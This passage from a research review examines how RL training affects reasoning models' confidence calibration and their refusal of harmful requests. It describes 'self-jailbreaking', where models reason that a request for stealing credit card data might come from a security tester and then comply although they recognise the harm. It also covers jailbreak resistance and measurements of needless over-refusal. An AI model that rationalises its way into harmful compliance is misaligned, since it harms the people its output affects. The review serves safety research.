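However, some of their figures don't fit the printed definitions. PCE sums a subset of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger, yet the table shows a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. The team may have averaged over only the overconfident bins. The paper also defines token-based confidence as the product of the token probabilities, which would usually be close to zero for a response of several hundred tokens, but the reported value is 0.88. That value is more likely a per-token average.

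The 2024 AIME also has only 30 problems, so solving two more would raise accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. The team sampled eight responses to each problem to follow the run, which reduces the noise from individual attempts but not the noise from having so few problems.

### The proposed repair

Ma and colleagues propose training the answer and the stated confidence separately, a method they call DCPO. The model writes its confidence after its answer. GRPO then computes one advantage for the reasoning and answer, based on correctness, and another for the confidence, based on how close it is to a target. The target is halfway between the rollout's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the share of its group that was correct. For example, if 3 of 8 rollouts are correct, the target is about 0.69 for a correct rollout and 0.19 for a wrong one.

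DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.372 for stated confidence after ordinary GRPO. When the team kept the confidence reward but stopped separating the two advantages, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

The team argues that separation is needed because accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. If correct responses tend to carry higher confidence, making them more likely raises average confidence, which is already too high. But the team holds accuracy fixed in the proof when deriving how to improve calibration. Suppose training moves 10 percentage points of probability from wrong responses to correct ones without changing the confidence attached to each response. Accuracy rises by 10 points and average confidence by at most 10, so the gap between them can't widen. The evidence that separation helps therefore comes from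 the experiments rather than this proof.

### Better calibration in a second set of runs

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward that ignored confidence, but got more favorable results. They trained some copies on DeepScaleR math and others on code, with three random seeds for each subject, and tested every copy on both subjects. The table shows stated confidence before and after training.

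| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Math | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.644 → 0.775 |
| Code | Code | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 | 0.690 → 0.753 |
| Code | Math | 43.9% → 56.4% | 0.472 → 0.335 | 0.644 → 0.734 |
| Math | Code | 45.5% → 49.5% | 0.418 → 0.315 | 0.690 → 0.721 |

Both measures improved in every row, even when the test was on the other subject. For the copies trained and tested on math, ECE fell by 27 points and accuracy rose by 27 points, as one would expect if the model kept stating about 90% confidence while its accuracy rose toward that level. That can't explain the gain in AUROC, but AUROC varied a good deal between seeds.

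The two teams' results for stated confidence disagree mainly on AUROC, which fell in Ma and colleagues' run. The prompts may be one reason, since Fan and colleagues told the model to list specific steps that could be wrong before giving its confidence, while Ma and colleagues asked only for a number. Fan and colleagues also allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens in math training, compared with 3,000 for Ma and colleagues. Neither team tested whether these differences matter.

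Fan and colleagues also tested DCPO independently, with mixed results. On math, its ECE was 0.217, no better than ordinary GRPO's 0.199, although its AUROC was higher (0.848 against 0.775). DCPO's ECE was clearly lower than GRPO's only when the model was trained on code and tested on math (0.205 against 0.335).

The result also depends on how researchers read a model's stated confidence. Models tend to reuse a few values, such as 0.9, so right and wrong answers often get the same number. Fan and colleagues replaced the number the model wrote with an average over the digits it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the math-trained GRPO model's AUROC on math from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining. Some apparent poor self-knowledge therefore comes from the last step, when the model turns a range of probabilities into one number.

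Their own method, CREDO, avoids that step. It reserves two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and trains their relative probability directly to match correctness. With one of the seeds, its ECE on math was 0.094, compared with 0.174 for GRPO, and its accuracy was also higher (75.3% against 71.7%).

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses a single reward for both the answer and the confidence. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

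correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap is the Brier score for a single answer.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when right and −0.6² = −0.36 when wrong, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states full confidence, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Under the ordinary reward, its expected reward would be 0.6 whatever confidence it stated.

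If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reward is 0, which is less than the expected reward for any accurately rated answer with some chance of being right.

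This protection depends on the penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.07, lower than that of the deliberately wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues' reward for stated confidence on math problems is the same formula multiplied out.

### RLCR against ordinary RL

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary RL by training pairs of models from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, using the same problems for both models in a pair. One pair trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs removed, and another on 15,000 math problems. The models trained with ordinary RL learned only to answer, and the researchers asked for their confidence afterward.

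The tests outside the training domain covered trivia, common sense and graduate-level science. They also included math for the models trained on HotpotQA, and HotpotQA for the models trained on math.

| Training data | Model | Accuracy, in domain | ECE, in domain | Accuracy, outside | ECE, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
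| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Math | before RL | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | ordinary RL | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Ordinary RL lowered ECE in the training domain and raised it elsewhere. The HotpotQA control scored almost exactly as a model would if it stated 100% confidence in every answer, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE equal to its error rate (37% in domain and 46% outside). Its calibration improved on HotpotQA because it made fewer errors there. On the other tests its accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made its calibration worse.

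The increase outside the domain was modest, because the base model was already badly overconfident. The increase also depended on the prompt. Prompting the HotpotQA control to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE outside the domain from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40.

Calibration appears to worsen even without training on math. ECE outside the training domain rose by 0.06 after training on HotpotQA, a reading task with the same kind of reward, and by 0.04 after training on math. The two sets of outside tests only partly overlap, so these figures don't show which training harms calibration more.

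RLCR reduced in-domain accuracy by less than 1 point compared with ordinary RL. It also had the model analyze its uncertainty, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE was 0.09 in domain and 0.26 out of domain, still far better than the control with the analysis (0.34 and 0.39).

Fan and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The model solved 68.2% of the math problems, compared with 70.6% after ordinary GRPO, and 55.3% of the code problems, compared with 58.1%. Its ECE was lower than the GRPO model's on both sets of problems.

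RLCR doesn't fully fix calibration outside the training domain, where an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 means that confidence differs from accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues also found that a model trained with RLCR could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

### Overconfidence from GRPO's normalization

A model can become overconfident even under a reward that favors accurate probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no events with random outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the predicted probability equals the true one.

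In an initial simulation, each question belonged to one of 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A minimal model learned to choose a prediction between 1% and 99% for each category. When trained with GRPO, the model predicted 1% for categories with a true probability below 50% and 99% for those above 50%.

In the other experiment, they used results from real laboratory experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given cell trait. They compared GRPO with PPO, RLOO, and a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group.

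| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Each experiment used the same data, reward and starting model, so the task alone can't explain the overconfidence. Comparing the two versions of GRPO shows that the division caused it.

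For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher than the 70% prediction. If it doesn't, the 90% prediction scores 1.10 lower. Its average score is therefore about 0.15 lower (0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ −0.15), which correctly favors the 70% prediction. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between the 0.25 gain and the 1.10 loss, because the better prediction always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. The 90% prediction then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training favors it.

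The gene experiment somewhat exaggerates GRPO's disadvantage. Bereket and Leskovec chose the best checkpoint for each of the other algorithms by validation reward and used the same point in training for GRPO, whose validation reward had started to fall much earlier. They wanted to see where GRPO's predictions would end up. An earlier GRPO checkpoint would probably have been less overconfident.

This mechanism requires a reward that scores the model's stated probability. Ordinary math RLVR ignores confidence, so the mechanism can't explain the rise in Ma and colleagues' run. It is more relevant to fixes such as RLCR. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the squared-error reward has a similar bias under GRPO, though they did not train a model with it. Damani and colleagues trained with such a reward, using a modified version of GRPO, and got an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA. One difference is that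 a single random outcome decides the score of every prediction in Bereket and Leskovec's groups, while RLCR scores each rollout's prediction on whether that rollout's own answer is correct.

### Reasoning models that express confidence better

Comparisons of released models give the most favorable evidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with related non-reasoning ones on six sets of questions. Each model answered, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure.

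The table shows three of the pairs on two sets of factual questions. Each arrow goes from the non-reasoning model to the reasoning model.

| Models | TriviaQA, accuracy | TriviaQA, ECE | NonambigQA, accuracy | NonambigQA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4-32B, GLM-Z1-32B | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
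| EXAONE-3.5-32B, EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

These calibration gains, unlike those in the GRPO runs, can't be a side effect of higher accuracy, because ECE fell even where the reasoning model got fewer answers right. On TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen model chose one of two confidence levels, centered on 85% and 95%, for more than 80% of its answers, while the distilled model used a wider range.

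Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the model does while reasoning, such as considering alternatives and going back over its steps. When they cut the reasoning short at different points, they found that calibration gradually improved as the reasoning went on in reasoning models but not in non-reasoning models. Removing the alternatives and revisions from the reasoning made calibration significantly worse. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason this way.

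The last result helps separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Reasoning before answering can improve calibration even if the RL that taught the model to reason made it more confident. But longer reasoning doesn't always help. Damani and colleagues cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which reasoning models could become even more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply.

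The 33-of-36 result provides little evidence about the effect of RL itself, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a distilled model and the other separately trained pairs may differ in data as well as method. Comparing Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and off should be the cleanest test, but the published figures for thinking mode are identical in every column to those for another model, QwQ. At least one of the two sets is probably a copying error, so neither is reliable.

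The choice of comparison model also favors the reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues compared them with instruction-tuned chat models, whose own post-training may have harmed their calibration. To support the claim that standard RL objectives often erode calibration, Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which came out more than a year before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. A reasoning model could therefore be better calibrated than its chat counterpart but worse calibrated than the base model they share.

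## Evidence on refusals of harmful requests

Comparisons of safety refusals also depend on the starting model. Developers usually teach refusal after pretraining, so a reasoning model built directly on a base model may never have learned to refuse. Several studies find that reasoning models comply with far more harmful requests than related chat models, but most of the reasoning models they tested learned to reason through distillation or other supervised training. RLVR has weakened refusal much less in experiments so far, though these used short training runs.

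### Compliance before and after reasoning training

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject, a safety benchmark, without any jailbreak. GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help), and any score above 1 counted as compliance. The non-reasoning models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests and the reasoning models with 60% to 95%. The table shows how each reasoning model was trained, according to Yong and Bach.

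| Reasoning model | Reasoning training | Listed base model |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | supervised | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distillation | Qwen |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation | Llama-3.1 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | supervised and RL | Phi-4-mini |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | unknown | Qwen3 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | distillation, then RL | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
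| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RL | Qwen3 |

The s1.1 models are the clearest comparison because they started from chat models that already refused harmful requests. They show that supervised training on only 1,000 science, math and puzzle examples can remove most of these refusals.

The evidence about RL is weaker. Nvidia trained Nemotron with RL starting from a distilled R1 model, but Yong and Bach compared it with an earlier ancestor, a Qwen chat model. In tests by two other groups, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model already complied with 66% and 82% of StrongReject requests, so most of Nemotron's compliance could predate its RL.

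UniReason is the only model in the table trained with RL alone. Yong and Bach list its base model as "Qwen3", which could mean the pretrained model or the chat model. If its RL started from the pretrained model, comparing it with the chat model would overstate what RL changed.

Compliance rates also depend on the judge. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim et al., 2026) had several language models vote on each response and found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with 78% of StrongReject requests. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and found 54%.

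Models that learn to reason through distillation don't always give harmful responses at such high rates. The Qwen team relied on distillation for its smaller models, but in Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 4.5% of StrongReject requests. The rate was higher for smaller versions, at 8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 36% for the 1.7-billion one and 66% for the 0.6-billion one. But Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 35% of the requests in HarmBench, another safety benchmark, so its low rate on StrongReject doesn't mean it is safe in general.

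### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

Yong and Bach use the term "self-jailbreaking" for cases in which a model reasons its way past its safety training without any trick by the user. In one example, a user asked s1.1-7B for a strategy to steal customers' credit card data. The model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, though nothing in the request implied this, and then complied. Other models reasoned that a request was fictional, educational or possibly legal somewhere.

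Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the compliant responses, depending on the model, so it does not explain many of the failures. GPT-5 identified these cases, and its judgments agreed well with human labels on 250 examples.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning also described the request as harmful or illegal. This figure is high partly because the instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as rationalizing a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful.

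A separate test gives better evidence that the models still recognized harm. When asked whether the StrongReject requests were safe, they labeled 95% to 99% unsafe. All the requests were harmful, however, so a model that called everything unsafe would also have scored well. Using a measure on which such a model could not score well, In and colleagues found near-perfect detection in seven reasoning models, all trained by supervised learning on reasoning traces.

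Yong and Bach tested whether the rationalizing sentences affect the model, using 102 cases they had labeled by hand. They first found directions in the model's activations that correspond to compliance and to perceived harmfulness. A rationalizing sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harmfulness score by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer rationalized, both scores barely changed. Pushing the activations back toward perceived harmfulness after a rationalizing sentence brought back refusals.

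These interventions show that the sentences influence what the model does next, but not why reasoning training made them common. Yong and Bach found none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user", in s1.1's training data, so the model was not copying them from there.

To restore refusals, Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of safety reasoning to s1.1's 1,000 training examples and retrained the 7-billion-parameter version from the same Qwen chat model. Its compliance with harmful requests on StrongReject fell from 80% to 5%, with no loss in reasoning performance. The same approach reduced a Llama model's compliance from 82% to 8%. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, the retrained models still complied with 20% and 25% of requests.

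Rationalizing still appeared in about 37% of the repaired Qwen model's safe responses, but the model refused anyway. Since both repaired models had learned to reason from supervised examples, the experiment doesn't show whether 50 examples would be enough to repair a model after a long RL run.

### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the point at which a model becomes less likely to refuse. They trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether it would refuse, then applied the probe throughout the prompt and the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, leveled off at about the value seen in well-aligned models, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which are a fixed template marking the end of the reasoning.

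The team tested distilled R1 models and several models it classifies as trained with RLVR, including QwQ, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking. The Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models showed little or no drop. RLVR therefore doesn't always produce the drop, though the comparison can't establish whether it contributes to the drop in other models.

The probe may detect harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because its training examples of refusals came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, while its examples of normal answers came from ordinary conversations. In that case, the high score during the reasoning would mean that the model recognized the harmful topic, as the models did in Yong and Bach's classification test. Training the probe on equally harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would help distinguish between these explanations.

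An intervention gives stronger evidence. The team identified attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) that lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the harmful-response rate to below 10% in poorly aligned models, so these heads affect whether the model refuses, whatever the probe measures.

Yong and Bach found that perceived harmfulness fell sentence by sentence during the reasoning, while Yin, Leong and colleagues found that the refusal signal stayed high until the end. The difference may come from the models or from what each group measured. A model's estimate of harm could decline gradually while its score on a refusal probe stays high.

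Both studies suggest that the reasoning itself contributes to compliance. When Yin, Leong and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. Yong and Bach cite earlier work by Jiang and colleagues in which preventing reasoning models from thinking made them substantially safer. The weights were the same with and without the reasoning, so these models still had some ability to refuse.

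### RLVR runs that mostly preserve refusals

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six RLVR models and two models trained by supervised learning with the models they started from. All were Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Five of the RLVR models were trained on math problems and one on code. The safety tests contained 1,418 prompts from five sets, including 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful.

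The study reports that the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after RLVR and rose by about 25 points after supervised training. The table shows the results for each model. The last column is calculated from the published rates and weights every prompt equally.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful on BeaverTails | Change on all five sets, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
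| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, math | 26.1% → 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, math (GRPO) | 62.6% → 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, math (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% → 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, math | 14.3% → 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, math | 9.9% → 15.7% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | +15.2 |
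| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | +34.3 |

The average decline in the harmful-response rate after RLVR comes entirely from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most BeaverTails prompts before training. In the other four runs, it rose by 2.4 points on average. The 32-billion-parameter model's increase on BeaverTails is nearly four times its standard error if the two samples are independent, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

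A second classifier, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 4, also showed this model becoming more harmful on BeaverTails, with its average score rising from 1.09 to 1.35. The two classifiers gave conflicting results for the model trained on code, whose score on the second classifier fell from 1.45 to 1.20.

The results suggest that RLVR damages refusals far less than supervised training does, though they don't show that it fully preserves them. The three models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct make the best comparison because they share a starting point. However, their data and amount of training differed, so the gap may not be entirely due to the training method.

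The test conditions also limit the conclusion. Cho and colleagues used a bare prompt without the control tokens of the models' usual chat format, and chat models may refuse less often in an unfamiliar format. The team's own training runs also used early stopping, and they report that RLVR maintained or "modestly" improved reasoning performance. A run that changes a model's reasoning only modestly may also have little effect on its refusals.

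### What the safety theorem assumes

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to preserve safety. They treat a response as following one of many possible paths. Path r has probability p_ref(r) in the starting model, a chance of success g(r) and a chance of being safe s(r). With β as the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy under RLVR gives the path a probability proportional to

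p_ref(r) × w(r), where w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

Training therefore makes successful paths more likely, and the resulting change in the average safety of responses to a prompt is

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The covariance and the average are both over the starting model's paths. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and average safety doesn't change. If successful paths tend to be less safe, average safety falls.

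The main weakness is that the theorem treats each prompt separately. Math training includes no harmful requests, so the theorem predicts no change in how the model responds to them. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others. Che and colleagues' trivia experiment showed that learning to abstain on hard questions could make a model abstain on easy ones as well. Learning to solve math problems might similarly make a model more willing to fulfill harmful requests, but the theorem excludes this possibility by assumption.

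Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit on the change in average safety when independence fails. The limit depends on how far training moves the probabilities of the paths and can be too loose to be useful. Suppose each path either always succeeds or always fails, and the starting model succeeds half the time. With a drift penalty as small as the study's (0.0001 or 0.001), the best policy succeeds almost always. The limit then allows a change of 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

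### Why RL may forget less than supervised training

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a more general reason why RL might do less damage. In experiments with language and robotics models, RL preserved earlier knowledge and capabilities better than supervised fine-tuning that reached similar performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's output distribution moved on the new task, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

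RL trains a model on its own responses. If some of those responses already solve a problem, RL can make such solutions more common without teaching the model a new way of writing. Supervised training can instead push the model toward another system's phrasing and habits, even where the task doesn't require it. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that, among the possible solutions to a task, RL tends to find those closest to the original model.

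Lee and colleagues' safety repair provides some evidence that the source of the training responses matters. They used supervised training, but on responses the model had generated itself. The repaired Qwen3-8B was much safer, and its average reasoning score rose slightly, from 76.1% to 78.4%. By contrast, training Qwen3-1.7B on safety responses from a distilled R1 model of similar size lowered its reasoning score by 22.6 points. Supervised training may therefore harm reasoning less when the examples resemble what the model would have written anyway.

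Neither *RL's Razor* nor Cho and colleagues' study shows that long, large-scale RL is harmless. If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original state, a run that moves it far enough should cause more forgetting, even if RL finds the solution closest to the original model. *RL's Razor* also states its result for knowledge and capabilities, not for refusals. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL at that scale but started from a base model, so R1-Zero can't show how much refusal such a run would remove from a chat model.

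### Training that raises refusals

RL can also make a model refuse more when the reward favors refusal. DeepSeek's second RL stage for R1 included a reward model for harmlessness. DeepSeek reports that R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on Chinese SimpleQA mainly because safety RL made it decline some questions. A drop in factual accuracy after RL can therefore reflect more refusals rather than more hallucination.

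Even after training with a reward for harmlessness, R1 on its own rejected almost none of the jailbreaks in DeepSeek's test. Such a reward can therefore raise refusals on some prompts without making a model robust to attacks.

Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a reward based on a safety classifier and a check on the response format. The average of four rates, three for harmful responses and one for over-refusal, fell from 48% to 37%. Reasoning performance rose slightly.

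OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI reported that this made its o-series models more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Reasoning can therefore support refusal when training teaches the model to use it for this purpose. But Yong and Bach note that sophisticated attacks can still succeed against reasoning models with this kind of training.

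Recent commercial and open reasoning models can also keep refusing harmful requests. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 leading models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and a Qwen3 thinking model. When a short prompt contained the harmful request in full, none of the models fully complied with any of 100 requests. The models refused less often when they had to infer the harmful goal, but greater reasoning effort increased refusals in that setting. The study counted a response as compliance only if it received the maximum harmfulness score, so its compliance rates aren't comparable with Yong and Bach's much higher ones.

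### The cost in over-refusal

Safety repairs can make a model refuse harmless requests. Researchers often measure this with XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as asking how to kill a Python process. Results for the same repair can differ widely. The table shows two groups' results for repairs of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 safety reasoning examples, and SafePath trains the model to begin its reasoning with a short reminder about safety.

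| Study | Repair | Harmful responses on StrongReject | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues | STAR-1 | 73.5% → 9.0% | 0% → 30.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | STAR-1 | 63.6% → 47.9% | 1.2% → 2.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | SafePath | 63.6% → 64.9% | 1.2% → 0% |

The over-refusal rates in Lee and colleagues' study are probably low because the repairs had little effect. In their tests, STAR-1 reduced harmful responses much less than it did in tests by In and colleagues, and SafePath did not reduce them at all on StrongReject. Lee and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights in every run, which may have weakened the repairs. An over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the harmful-response rate of the same trained model.

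The measured over-refusal rate can depend just as much on the grader. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that one fine-tuned Gemma model had an over-refusal rate on XSTest of 0% when graded by Llama Guard 3 and 36% when graded by a search for typical refusal phrases. Llama Guard misses needless refusals because it checks whether a response is safe, and a needless refusal is safe.

Experiments by In and colleagues show that the mix of training examples strongly affects the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Their repair, AltTrain, teaches a model to restate the request, assess whether it is harmful, and then either stop or solve it. With no harmless examples in the training data, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful responses to only 2% of the test prompts but refused 84% of the harmless XSTest prompts. With 100 harmless examples, harmful responses rose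 to 14% and refusals of harmless prompts fell to 32%. With 500, the rates were 73% and 2%, so the repair had almost no effect on safety.

Increasing the whole dataset from 1,000 to 3,000 examples gave a better result, with 10% harmful responses and 2.4% over-refusal. Lee and colleagues' own repair reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful responses on HarmBench from 35% to 9%, while over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. They used the same type of classifier to select the training responses and to judge harmfulness, which may favor their method, but a separate classifier measured over-refusal. Repair evidently doesn't have to cause a high over-refusal rate.

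### Forgetting, a habit of solving, or missing safety tasks

Weaker refusals could simply result from forgetting during further training. Yong and Bach cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals even in models that don't reason at length. Forgetting would also fit the larger drops in refusals after supervised training, if such training changes a model more.

Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking differs from forgetting because the models still recognize harmful requests. That recognition rules out a loss of knowledge about harm, but the link between recognizing harm and refusing could still have weakened. Work they build on supports this possibility, since it found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations.

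In and colleagues instead blame a learned habit of solving every prompt. Reasoning examples for math and code typically restate a problem and then work toward a solution, and the trained model does the same with a harmful request. In one test, they told a 3-billion-parameter s1 model to check for harm first and refuse if it found any. The model called a request for a sexist email unethical, then wrote the email because the user had asked for it. This habit could also help explain why models abstain less often after math training and why they invent tool calls.

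The repair experiments only partly support this explanation. When In and colleagues removed the harm assessment from AltTrain's examples, training still lowered the harmful-response rate of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 82% to 32%. The full method lowered it to 14%, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on the assessment. The shortened examples still taught the model to stop without solving harmful requests, so they may have broken the habit in a simpler way.

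Cho and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the habit explanation. Their RLVR training also used only problems to be solved, yet harmful responses rose by just a few points in the models that started as chat models. The habit might strengthen with longer training, or it might come mainly from imitating written reasoning.

Both explanations are consistent with the training mix having no safety tasks. Without such tasks, nothing in training maintains refusals or teaches the model when not to solve a task. Adding just 50 safety examples can make a large difference, but they could work either by restoring the model's earlier refusals or by teaching it an exception to a new habit of solving whatever it is asked.

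Researchers could test whether a chat model loses refusals through forgetting or through a habit learned from long reasoning. They could train copies of the model on the same math problems, some with full reasoning and others with only short solutions, using the same number of training tokens. Both groups should lose refusals to a similar degree if forgetting is the main cause. If the habit is the cause, the copies trained on full reasoning should lose more, and they should regain many of their refusals when made to answer without reasoning.
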